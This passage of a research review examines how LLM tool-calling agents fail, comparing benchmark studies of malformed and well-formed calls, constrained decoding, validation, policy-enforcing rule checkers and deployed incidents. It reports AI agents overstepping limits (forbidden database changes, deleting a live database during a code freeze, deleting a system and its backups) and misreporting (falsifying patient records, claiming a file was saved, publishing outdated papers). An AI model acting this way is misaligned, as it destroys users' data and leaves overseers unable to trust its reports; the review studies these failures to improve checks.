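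A count of critical failures helps show what gets past a check, because the tools had already rejected the malformed calls. But it is based on a single case, and even if the 170 runs were a random sample, the true share could be as high as about 3 percent. Barke and colleagues also had a language model label 1,022 further runs, in which invalid invocations were prominent for some of the agent systems.

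In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in five simulated settings: an airline, a shop, a file system, a customer-relations platform and a medical records database. For each run, they labelled the first part of the task that the agent failed to complete. Their definition of failure excludes errors that the agent corrected, such as a mistyped command. None of their six categories covers malformed calls, so the study does not show what share of failures involved them.

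The study does give a picture of the errors that remain. GPT-4.1 failed 53 tasks in the part of the study used to develop the error categories. In 14 it had the right data but processed them wrongly, for example by miscalculating an average. In 13 it did not find all the data it needed, and in 12 it reached the limit on turns or text. In the other 14 it ignored user instructions, broke business rules or lost track of where it was. Some percentages elsewhere in the paper do not match these counts, so the proportions are approximate.

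Ten of the 13 failures to find data came from the medical setting. The tool there returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often assumed it was complete. Both the request for the record and the later calls that relied on the incomplete result were well-formed.

### Counts that include corrected errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts every error found in 148 agent runs, whether or not it affected the outcome. The runs come from two benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini had to answer GAIA questions by searching the web and reading files, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to fix bugs in software projects from SWE-Bench Lite. Four annotators with software engineering experience labelled 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run. Reviewers then checked 63 runs and changed the annotations on 5 to 6 percent of the steps. This suggests that the labels are fairly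 consistent, although reviewers who can see an existing label may be inclined to accept it.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions together account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42 percent. The paper's text gives only this combined number, so formatting errors make up at most 42 percent. Malformed tool calls make up even less, because the formatting label also covers badly executed code and badly structured output. In one example, an agent tried to print the first 20 entries of a directory listing. The listing was one long piece of text, so the program printed its first 20 characters, each on a separate line. The annotators labelled this a formatting error, although the code was valid and ran.

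The prompts for the software tasks may also have raised the number, because an agent with more instructions has more opportunities to break one. Deshpande and colleagues added limits on output length and instructions to explore the code, partly to provoke errors.

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on escape-room puzzles, which they solve by calling real functions, for instance to unzip a file, find the shortest route through a network or calculate a checksum. The result of one call often becomes the input to another. A puzzle at difficulty 10 links ten tools and objects in this way, and one at difficulty 20 links twenty. When a call fails, the puzzle's server returns a message with the reason. The researchers sorted the failures by these messages, so they did not need annotators to classify them.

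At difficulty 10, GPT-5 made an average of 61.5 calls per puzzle. Of these, 8.7 left out at least one required parameter and another 1.0 had the wrong request structure, so about 16 percent were malformed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.0 errors of either kind at that level. The table shows six of the eleven models whose errors the researchers analysed, with shares calculated from the published averages.

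| Model | Malformed calls per puzzle, difficulty 10 | Share of all calls | Malformed calls per puzzle, difficulty 20 | Share of all calls | Puzzles solved, difficulty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 1.3% | 1.1 | 0.5% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 6.2 | 4.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 9.7 | 15.8% | 12.9 | 10.7% | 20% |
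| MiniMax-M2 | 2.6 | 4.5% | 13.4 | 8.9% | 5% |

These shares are probably too low. The total appears to include calls that only inspect an object, which are hard to get wrong. Guo and colleagues also list values of the wrong type and references to nonexistent tools as error categories, but the published counts omit both, even though a check could stop them.

The shares are also fractions of all calls rather than of errors, but they can be roughly converted. A puzzle at difficulty 10 needs about 18 calls, so GPT-5 made about 43 more than necessary, and roughly a fifth of those were malformed. The rest include harmless repeats as well as real errors.

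Models that made few malformed calls still often made well-formed errors. At difficulty 20, Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 percent of its calls to tools that need earlier results before it had all of those results. Only 48 percent of its calls to such tools used values that the researchers could trace to the right source. In the rest, the model had guessed or used the wrong tool's output. A guessed number has the same type as the correct one, so it passes a type check.

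### When the tools change

Developers often change their tools, and an agent that has learned one version may make mistakes with the next. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed 22.1 percent.

To measure the effect on agents, the researchers wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers with a total of 1,272 tools. In one task, a user planning a business trip asks the agent to find the high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai on Wednesday morning and add them to a planning file. On average, a task gives the agent about 26 tools and takes 4.4 calls. A language model then rewrote the servers' code over several rounds, making one kind of change in each, such as adding a tool, tightening the limits on a parameter or rewording a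 description. Agents attempted the tasks on the original servers, then again after three rounds of changes and after five.

Most of the stronger models did worse on the changed servers. On a ten-point scale for completing the task, GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. All three also scored 4 to 12 percent lower in a smaller test with 50 older versions of real servers.

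The researchers then looked at the errors of these three models. A language model read each run and chose one of six labels for the earliest root cause, or none if the run was correct and efficient:

- Syntax violation: the call has a wrong parameter name, lacks a required parameter or breaks the schema in some other way.
- Tool misalignment: the agent chooses a tool that does not suit the task.
- Execution error: the tool and the form are right, but a value is wrong, such as a date.
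- Planning error: the agent skips a necessary step, gets stuck in a loop or stops too early.
- Reasoning error: the agent misreads a tool's output or ignores an error message.
- Redundancy: the agent repeats calls or makes unnecessary ones.

Of the labelled error types, only syntax violations would normally fail a format check. Neither syntax violations nor tool misalignment increased significantly when the tools changed. Planning and reasoning errors rose by 34.1 and 35.6 percent, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which. Its text gives these increases without the underlying counts, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the errors were syntax violations.

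One GPT-5.4 run shows how a schema change can lead to a well-formed error. The agent had to find trains from Hangzhou to Beijing. On the original server, it asked for all trains on the right date, and the search worked. The new version of the tool added two parameters, a minimum and a maximum price. The agent set both to 0, and the search found no trains. Zero is a valid number, and the maximum was not below the minimum, so even a rule comparing the two fields would have accepted the call. The agent made several more faulty calls, and its score for the task dropped from 10 to 4.

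The number of syntax violations may have stayed steady partly because the agents received the current tool descriptions at the start of each task, and the model that rewrote the code was supposed to keep old calls working. A change that breaks old calls or arrives halfway through a task could well produce more malformed calls.

The labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues classify the price example as a reasoning error, though it fits their definition of an execution error at least as well. They found that language models ranked runs by quality much as human experts did, but they report no such comparison for the error labels. Naming the cause of a failure seems to be much harder than ranking runs. When Deshpande and colleagues tested eight language models on runs their annotators had labelled, the best one identified both the place and the type of an error with 18 percent accuracy on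 the web tasks and 5 percent on the software tasks. GPT-5 did better in the tests by Barke and colleagues, which asked for only one critical failure per run. With extra evidence from automatic checks, it chose the same category as the annotators in 46 to 66 percent of cases. Newer models may be better at this, but for now labels from human annotators and server messages deserve more weight than labels from language models.

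### The malformed shares compared

The table below gives the malformed share in each study, together with the unit it counts.

| Study | What it counts | Malformed share |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | The first failure from which the agent did not recover, in 170 failed runs | 0.6% of failures |
| Song and colleagues | The first part of the task that failed, in 142 failed runs | Excluded if the agent corrected the call |
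| Liu and colleagues | The earliest root cause in each run, for three models | No significant rise after tool changes; share not given |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Every error, 841 in 148 runs | At most 42% of errors, if formatting errors are the measure |
| Guo and colleagues | Failed calls by type, for eleven models | 0 to 16% of all calls |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning. Counts of every failed call are useful for estimating how often agents need a second attempt. Critical failures help explain why tasks still fail even though the tools reject malformed calls, and almost all of these failures involved something other than the form of a call.

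### How the labels fit slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

These labels mostly describe where a run went wrong, so they fit the human-error classes only loosely. The table lists the main labels under the nearest class, and a question mark means the label could also belong under another.

| Study | Slip | Lapse | Mistake | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | None | Departure from instructions or plan (?) | Misread tool output; misunderstood goal | Departure from instructions or plan (?) |
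| Song and colleagues | Data processed wrongly (?) | Lost track of position | Failure to find all the data | Business rule broken (?) |
| Liu and colleagues | Execution error (?) | Planning error (?) | Reasoning error; tool misalignment (?) | None |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Formatting error (?); wrong tool selected (?) | Context handling failure (?) | Misidentified problem; misread tool output | Failure to follow instructions (?) |
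| Guo and colleagues | Request with wrong structure (?) | Missing parameter (?) | Operation unsuited to the object | None |

The table omits labels that describe circumstances, such as an external service that is down, a website that blocks automated visitors, or a limit on the number of turns, because these are not agent errors.

No label clearly identifies slips, but some individual cases can be recognised as slips. In one run that Deshpande and colleagues describe, the agent announced that it would pass a task to its search agent, then wrote valid code that only printed the task on the screen. This was a slip in Reason's terms, but the annotators recorded it as choosing the wrong tool, with a high impact.

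Some errors that look like mistakes may also be slips. Song and colleagues took operations that agents had got wrong, such as averaging a list of times, and gave the model only the information needed for that one step. The model then did them correctly every time. The researchers attribute the original errors to distraction by the instructions, messages and tool outputs that had accumulated in the model's input. If they are right, many of these failures are more like slips than gaps in knowledge.

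In the airline setting of the same experiment, some errors labelled as broken business rules were booking changes that the rules did not allow, yet the model applied the same rules correctly when it saw them in isolation. This suggests that ignorance of the rules didn't cause the errors, but it doesn't show that the agents broke the rules on purpose. The label also includes cases in which the agent wrongly told a customer that an upgrade was forbidden, so there was no booking call for a check to inspect.

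Tests in which a target conflicts with a rule provide better evidence on deliberate rule-breaking. The agent that falsified patient records to meet a recruitment target used a valid command, but one case does not show how often agents do this.

### Failed tasks and harmful actions

All five studies are mainly about whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they cause harm. A failure can be harmless, as when an agent cannot solve an escape-room puzzle. An agent can also do harm while reaching its goal, for example by falsifying records. A benchmark that scores only the goal would count that run as a success. Both Barke and colleagues and Song and colleagues would have left it out, because they analysed only failed runs.

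Of the five, only Deshpande and colleagues rated the impact of each error, as low, medium or high. About 44 percent of the errors in the group that contains formatting errors and ignored instructions were rated low. Problems with outside services were rare, but the researchers warn that they can be catastrophic because agents often cannot recover from them. A simple count therefore gives a lot of weight to low-impact errors. The ratings concern the agent's work and don't measure losses to a customer or a third party.

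Error counts per run also don't distinguish an agent that stops from one that acts on a bad result. In one task Liu and colleagues describe, a user wanted a public web page with the five latest papers on robots and other AI systems with bodies. After the description of its page-fetching tool changed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added unsuitable search settings to a web address, and the search failed. The agent noted that it could not get the latest papers, and published a page listing papers from 2023 instead. The researchers recorded one planning error, and would have recorded the same if the agent had given up without publishing anything. Both the faulty address and the call that published the page were well-formed.

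The mix of errors also depends on the age of the models, because malformed calls and well-formed errors do not decline at the same rate. Many of the labelled runs came from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have all had several successors. In the escape-room puzzles at difficulty 10, the malformed share of calls fell by more than nine-tenths, from 15.8 percent with GPT-5 to 1.3 percent with GPT-5.4. The share of puzzles left unsolved fell by about two-thirds, from 52 to 17 percent. If other tasks follow the same pattern, newer agents will make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors will be well-formed.

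## Experiments that add checks to agents

Labelled runs record the errors agents make but don't show what a check would change, so researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the check. Recent experiments cover three kinds of check: constrained decoding, which keeps the model from writing a malformed call; validation with a retry, which rejects an invalid call and lets the model try again; and fixed rules, which refuse calls that break a policy. Each reduces the errors it targets, but correct actions increase much less. Some failures that would have stopped a call instead become valid calls with wrong values.

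### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In constrained decoding, before each pick, a program works out from the schema which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all others to zero. When the refund agent reaches the currency field, only "EUR" and "GBP" remain possible, so it can't write "euros".

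Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a format constraint on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with reference answers. Three small open models each answered 40 requests in five runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote only valid calls, and their shares of correct calls were 55.5 and 54.5 percent with or without the constraint. Qwen3-8B wrote malformed calls 15.5 percent of the time. The constraint removed all of these, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent.

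The constraint raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were well-formed but wrong from 32.5 to 42.5 percent. On balance, about a third of the malformed calls became correct, and two-thirds became wrong calls that no format check would stop. This is a rough estimate because Verma gives no results for individual calls, and some may also have changed from right to wrong.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of errors that remain when every call fits its schema. The model can pick the wrong one of several valid values, invent a value that happens to be on the list of permitted values, or leave out an optional value that it could have inferred.

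Restricting a model to a list of tool names can also make it act when it should not. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted small models to a list of valid names. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool rose from 49.5 to 78.1 percent. In another, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score fell from 83.6 to 60.9 percent even though the list included "None", probably because the model called a tool when none was suitable. Some lists lack that option, and *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a list of ten tool names is most likely to rule out the answer that names no tool. If a customer only asks when a kettle will be back in stock, an agent that must choose between refund tools could send an unwanted but well-formed refund.

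In Verma's tests, the constraint slowed generation modestly, reducing tokens per second by 5 to 21 percent. It probably helps newer models less, since the best ones made almost no malformed calls in the escape-room puzzles.

### Valid outputs with wrong values

Benchmarks of structured output measure the same gap on a larger scale. In these tests, a model copies information from a text into a schema, much as an agent does when it fills in a tool call. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 records drawn from Wikipedia, 209 from documents converted to text, and 115 from meeting transcripts. It scored schema fit and the correctness of each value separately. For each source, the table shows the model with the most correct values, along with GPT-5.4.

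| Source | Model | Outputs that fit the schema | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Documents | GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 54.6% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Meetings | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 18.0% |

In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target market as "25 to 35". The value has the right type and looks plausible, so only comparing it with the transcript would expose the error.

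The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. A value counts as correct only if it matches the answer exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the answer is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. Giving partial credit for overlapping words raised GPT-5.4's score on the Wikipedia records to 88.7 percent. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and agents that reason before acting may do better.

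### How a visible failure becomes a silent one

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks for the €49.90 back but gives no order number. The agent should ask for the number or look it up. An agent that skips this step might send

`issue_refund(amount=49.90, currency="EUR")`

The required-fields check rejects this call, and the failure appears in the shop's log. With constrained decoding, the same error can take a different course:

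1. The agent starts a refund call, and the schema requires an order number.
2. The number has to begin with two capital letters and a hyphen, so the model can't leave the field empty or write "unknown".
3. Only digits can follow, and the model can't close the field until there are five.
4. The model writes the digits it finds most probable, perhaps from an example in its instructions, and produces "FR-48231".
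5. The call passes every syntactic check.

The payment service refuses the refund if no such order exists, so the failure is visible again. If the order does exist, a stranger may get the money. A retry can lead to the same result, because telling the model that the order number is missing prompts it to supply one.

No experiment found so far measures exactly the case where an agent lacks a required value and acts anyway. The closest is *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), which tested 22 open models on converting 995 workplace emails, such as IT support requests and equipment loans, into structured records. In one condition, the schema and an example appeared only in the prompt. In another, the software also enforced the schema. The table gives the totals for all models.

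| Outcome | Schema only in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed outputs, but wrong values and extra fields rose by 46 percent, and slightly fewer outputs were completely correct. Part of the rise comes from how errors are counted, since a failed output has no values to mark as wrong. Some of the "wrong" values may also be harmless rewordings, because the records include free text such as fault descriptions.

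Rescued failures do not explain the whole change. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had only one failed output to rescue, yet its completely correct outputs fell from 433 to 364. In contrast, the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced fewer outputs with at least one error, down from 790 to 605. Missing fields disappeared, and the number of outputs with a wrong value hardly changed. For a weak model, then, enforcement can replace a visibly missing field with a correct value as well as a wrong one.

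Singh and colleagues also ran three models on the meeting transcripts with and without enforcement. Their benchmark gives an output zero for its values if it breaks the schema, so the same rough calculation is possible as for Verma's tool calls. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the models that produced valid outputs more often under enforcement.

| Model and task | Rise in valid outputs | Rise in correct values or calls | Rise in valid but wrong ones |
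|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tool calls | 15.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, meetings | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, meetings | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

On this estimate, between 23 and 35 percent of the outputs that became valid were also correct. GPT-5.4's valid outputs, however, fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent under enforcement, and its correct values fell from 18.0 to 17.3 percent, so a provider's enforcement does not always guarantee the required format in practice.

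In all these tasks, the model could have found the right values for the records in the emails. In the refund case, the agent has no order number to find, so the share of wrong calls could be higher.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving the model another valid option, such as a tool for asking the customer a question, but this works only if the model can call that tool. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that a schema for the agent's final answer could block the tokens that begin a tool call. The shop's agent might then give an answer that fits the schema but reports a refund it never sent.

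### Validation, an error message and a retry

In Gecko, the simulated environment described earlier, validation with an error message is one part of a rehearsal that takes place before the agent uses any tool that changes something:

1. The agent proposes a call, and Gecko checks its form with fixed rules and its meaning with a helper model.
2. If the call fails, the agent receives a message that names the faulty argument and the reason.
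3. If the call passes, a language model writes a plausible response from the tool and updates a summary of the task so far.
4. At the end of the attempt, another model compares this summary with the user's request and lists what is still missing.
5. The agent tries again, up to three times, and a plan that succeeds guides its run with the real tools.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on tasks from the Berkeley benchmark that take several rounds of conversation. GPT-4o solved 61.0 percent of them alone and 72.0 percent after rehearsing in Gecko. Accuracy fell only to 70.5 percent when the researchers removed the checks on arguments, but to 61.5 percent when they removed the comparison of the result with the user's request. Most of the improvement came from that comparison. The researchers removed both parts of the argument checks, the fixed rules and the helper model's check, together,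 so the rules' own contribution is unknown.

Newer models gained less from the whole procedure. On simulated retail and airline tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from 85.5 to 87.9 percent, while GPT-4o improved from 54.2 to 60.7 percent. On a set of simple tasks, allowing three retries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.25 to 96.5 percent, but it also raised the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents.

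A check of form made a much bigger difference in *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The method, meant for agents with many tools, splits the tools into small groups, and the model proposes a call from each group. A validator then discards calls to nonexistent tools and calls with wrong or missing argument names or values of the wrong type. The model answers the request again without receiving any error messages, choosing only among the tools whose calls passed.

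Given 20 tools, most of them irrelevant, Qwen2.5-3B made 53.54 percent of its calls correctly without the method and 64.77 percent with it. With the method but no validator, it made 52.24 percent correctly, so the other two steps brought no benefit on their own. The validator probably helps because a model often fails to fill in a tool that does not suit the request, so a format error suggests that the tool is wrong. If the shop's agent tries a tool for changing delivery addresses and has no address to enter, the failed call helps rule out that tool.

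The two results are hard to compare directly because Qwen2.5-3B is a small model that was given many irrelevant tools, and Chen and colleagues used the check to choose between tools rather than to correct a call. Their full method also improved GPT-4o-mini's results by 5.3 percentage points.

### Rules on tools, arguments and targets

Fixed rules can also refuse a well-formed call that breaks a policy, which is useful where the tools do not enforce the policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the airline's policy document includes two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules.

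Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote 45 rules for the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom tasks. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the software applies the rules as written. For each call, the software looks up the current state of the database and the record of earlier steps. It then allows the call only under the following condition:

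allow = at least one permission applies, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no rule fails for lack of data

The rules require that the order belong to the customer in the conversation and that the customer has confirmed the change. These rules check more than the form of a call, because a check of form alone would treat two identical calls the same way.

Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks in three conditions: without the rules, with an unexplained refusal of any call that broke a rule, and with a refusal that named the rule and gave a hint. Without the rules, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, all well-formed enough for the tools to run. With the rules, they executed none, as the design guarantees.

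Across the two conditions with rules, the software blocked 1,702 calls. Only 17 failed the tools' argument schemas. Another 551 did not fit the agent's interface, almost all of them because telecom agents tried to use tools on the customer's own phone. An allowlist of tools would stop these. Roughly two-thirds of the blocked calls would have passed both kinds of check. For 572 calls, the agent lacked authority, for instance because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the order. For 411, it had skipped a required earlier step, and 313 broke a policy prohibition, such as the airline's limits on cancellations. Some calls belong to more than one group.

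The number of blocked calls greatly overstates the damage prevented. Agents often sent the same call again after a refusal that gave no reason, so the 983 blocked calls represented only 620 different actions. Some blocked calls were to tools the agent did not have, and these could not have changed anything even without the checks.

Some violations remained. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged a breach of the written policy in 9.7 percent of runs without the rules, 5.6 percent with rules that gave bare refusals and 6.5 percent with rules that gave hints. Some of the breaches flagged with the rules in place were the reviewing model's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the researchers had not turned into rules. In other cases, the rules relied on a record of the customer's consent that a separate model had produced incorrectly from the conversation.

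*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar system, Forge, which blocked 246 calls in 1,968 airline and retail runs. The largest group, 85 calls, lacked verification or consent. Another 71 concerned eligibility, and 71 had wrong details for services, refunds or charges. In 22 cases, the agent tried to add bags the passenger had not requested.

### Legitimate actions that checks block

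A check can also block an action that should have gone ahead. Two of the rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote are stricter than the benchmark policy the agents were supposed to follow, and they blocked 164 calls. Software faults blocked another 72. In total, about 14 percent of all blocked calls had no basis in the benchmark policy.

The agents' success rate also fell, from 72.7 percent of tasks without the rules to 68.9 percent with bare refusals and 70.9 percent with hints, though the drop with hints was small enough to be due to chance. The hints helped agents recover. Agents later met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 9.1 percent of cases where it had been blocked with a hint, compared with 5.5 percent after bare refusals. Results for single models are less reliable because each model attempted every task only once per condition. The largest model did worse with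 hints than with bare refusals, but in most of the tasks it solved only with bare refusals, no action was refused during the run with hints.

In Forge's runs with at least one blocked call, 76.5 percent of the airline tasks and 82.4 percent of the retail tasks still succeeded. These figures are harder to interpret because the block may have caused the remaining failures, or the agent may already have been in difficulty.

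Sankar and colleagues also tested whether the software could correct blocked calls. After the runs finished, it searched for a similar call that the rules would allow, and found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values. In 64 of these, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, but in 22 cases they had made the same change themselves later in the run, and 16 of those tasks succeeded. Such a correction always satisfies the rules, but it can still be the wrong action for the customer.

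Format and type checks reject few correct calls when the schema is accurate. In Gecko's test of single calls, the validator accepted every correct set of arguments. The model that judged whole attempts was less reliable: with simulated tools, it rejected 8.7 percent of successful attempts and accepted 12.5 percent of failed ones. During a rehearsal, a wrong rejection only leads to another attempt, but if the same judge screened calls to a live refund tool, a wrong rejection would delay a customer's refund.

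## Defects and incidents in deployed agents

Researchers choose the tasks, tools and checks in an experiment, but deployed agents often run with few checks of any kind. Evidence of what goes wrong in deployment comes mainly from developers' bug reports and public accounts of harm. Bug reports understate the share of harmful calls that are well-formed, because a malformed call usually produces an error message that a developer can report. Public accounts overstate that share, because malformed calls rarely do any damage and so rarely make the news.

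### Failures in agents that operate a screen

Some agents use the same windows and buttons as a person. Connecting software gives the model a screenshot or a list of on-screen elements, carries out the click or keystroke the model chooses, and reports the result. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how this software fails in 40 open-source applications. In one of them, a user asked the agent to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the message and clicked where the send button was, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click. The message was never sent, although the click had valid coordinates.

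The researchers confirmed 335 failures and sorted them by the phase in which they began.

| Phase | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | An agent taps element 70 on a screen with 66 elements |
| Choosing the next action | 104 | An agent keeps reopening a menu that its own screenshot tool closes |
| Executing the action | 82 | A program crashes because two coordinates have no comma between them |
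| Reporting the result | 61 | A tool reports success before the screen has changed |

In 119 of the 335 cases, the software behaved wrongly but no signal stopped the run. For example, one web agent reported that it had saved a file when it had not written one.

One of the three patterns among the 82 execution failures is schema mismatch, in which the model's output does not fit what the tool expects. Examples include the missing comma and an agent that called `functions.click_tool` when the tool's registered name had no such prefix. Most of the published examples are reasonable actions that failed because the software rejected their format, like the refund with its currency given as "euros".

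In a parameter-meaning error, the call fits the schema, but the software changes its meaning or fails to fill it in properly. One agent requested a scroll of 200 pixels, and the connecting software replaced that number with a system value of 500. A check before the replacement would have accepted the correct call and missed the wrong scroll that followed. Another agent had to solve a CAPTCHA and submitted a placeholder instead of the answer. A pattern rule could reject known placeholders.

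When a precondition is missing, the call is valid but the screen or computer is not ready for it. For example, one agent typed terminal commands without opening a terminal. A check can catch this error only by looking up the current state of the screen or computer.

Shao and colleagues give the number of affected applications for each pattern, along with an average or a median per application, which is enough to narrow down the counts:

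1. Parameter-meaning errors affect 10 applications, with an average of 1.70 each, so there are 17. The other two patterns share the remaining 65 failures.
2. Schema mismatches affect 25 applications, with a median of 2. At least 13 applications therefore have two or more and the other 12 have at least one, which makes at least 38.
3. Missing preconditions affect 13 applications, also with a median of 2, which makes at least 20 by the same reasoning.
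4. Schema mismatches therefore number between 38 and 45, and missing preconditions between 20 and 27.

By this calculation, 11 to 13 percent of the 335 failures were schema mismatches. Another percentage in the paper implies about 60 schema mismatches, but that would leave only 5 failures for the 13 applications with missing preconditions.

Fixed rules could also catch some failures in other phases. A range check against the current number of elements would reject the tap on element 70. In 21 cases, the software collected more text or images than the model could accept, such as a web page of over 530,000 tokens for a model with a limit of 128,000. A length check would detect this, although it tests the model's input rather than its action.

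### How copying a search changes the counts

Shao and colleagues collected the 335 failures in two steps. They first narrowed about 2,000 bug reports to 208 candidates. They checked closed reports by reading the discussions and the developers' fixes, and open ones by trying to reproduce the problem, using 62 tasks that they ran 20 times each. This confirmed 99 defects. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 applications and counted every case they could reproduce as a further failure. This second step added 236 failures, about 70 percent of the collection.

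The counts therefore depend heavily on how many applications share a programming mistake. Suppose users report two defects once each, a missing check for repeated actions and a defect that occurs only with one unusual website. If the researchers then find the first in 20 other applications and the second in none, the collection lists 21 cases of the first and one of the second, although users reported them equally often. The researchers also searched every application for every known mistake, which makes it less surprising that 90 percent of the applications had more than one type of defect.

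The search can find defects that users never noticed or reported, but it doesn't show how often each defect causes errors. A parser that fails on every tenth call and one that fails once a year each count as one defect, so 11 to 13 percent is a share of known defects, not of the errors agents make in use.

### A checker that reads the code

Shao and colleagues also built MalvaGuard, a program that scans an application's source code before release for places where a tool runs without a suitable check. They tested it on 20 further applications with 112 known defects. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were correct (57.3 percent precision). Those 86 made up 76.8 percent of the known defects (recall). Some of the 64 reports counted as wrong may be real defects that nobody had recorded, since the researchers compiled the list of known defects from bug reports, code changes and test runs.

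MalvaGuard found every schema mismatch and every parameter-meaning error on the list. The missing check for these errors belongs next to the code that makes the call, so a program can find the gap by reading a small region. MalvaGuard did worse on missing preconditions, which often depend on code in other files. In one web agent, it correctly flagged a function that marked an action as completed without looking at the page again, but it also wrongly flagged a 0.3-second pause that belonged to a recovery routine. A developer can use such a tool to find where a check should go, but it does not test individual calls while the agent is running.

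### Bug reports from multi-agent software

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed bug reports from 21 projects in which several agents can share a task. They used a language model to select 2,335 reports that seemed to concern agents working together, then reduced these to 944 by manual review. Coordination and execution problems were the largest category, at 22.0 percent, followed by problems with memory and shared state at 14.7 percent. Tool issues made up 9.2 percent. The researchers could identify causes for 540 of the 944 reports (57.2 percent), and 63 of those causes were faults in connecting agents to tools.

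Errors of form are scattered across several of the study's categories:

| Type of problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Call to a wrong or nonexistent tool | 28 |
| Badly structured message between agents | 12 |
| Model output in the wrong format | 12 |
| Wrong data type for an outside service | 10 |
| Wrong parameters for an outside service | 8 |

These 70 reports are 7.4 percent of the 944. Reports of tool parameters that do not fit their schema could add up to 17 more, raising the share to as much as 9.2 percent. In one of these, a managing agent delegated a task by sending a structured record to a tool that expected plain text. The share among actual failures is slightly higher, because 13.2 percent of the 944 reports only request new features.

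Other reports describe wrong values that were well formed. In one project, agents kept using the address example.com instead of the domain the user had specified, because the software did not pass the user's setting on to the tools. In another, wrong user IDs led agents to return other people's data. As in the example of the stranger's refund, the ID had a valid form but identified the wrong person. Rehman and colleagues found only one report of this kind, but that is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a valid ID for the wrong user may go unnoticed, whereas a type error stops the program and prompts the developer to look for the cause.

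### Harmful actions that became public

Several well-known incidents involve coding agents that deleted data. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted a live company database. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze meant to prevent changes, and that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the newsletter AI Eng Simplified, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

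In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, used Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to a new server. The agent ran commands in Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases, and deleted the live system and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss partly to missing safeguards, such as manual review. AI Eng Simplified adds that the agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake.

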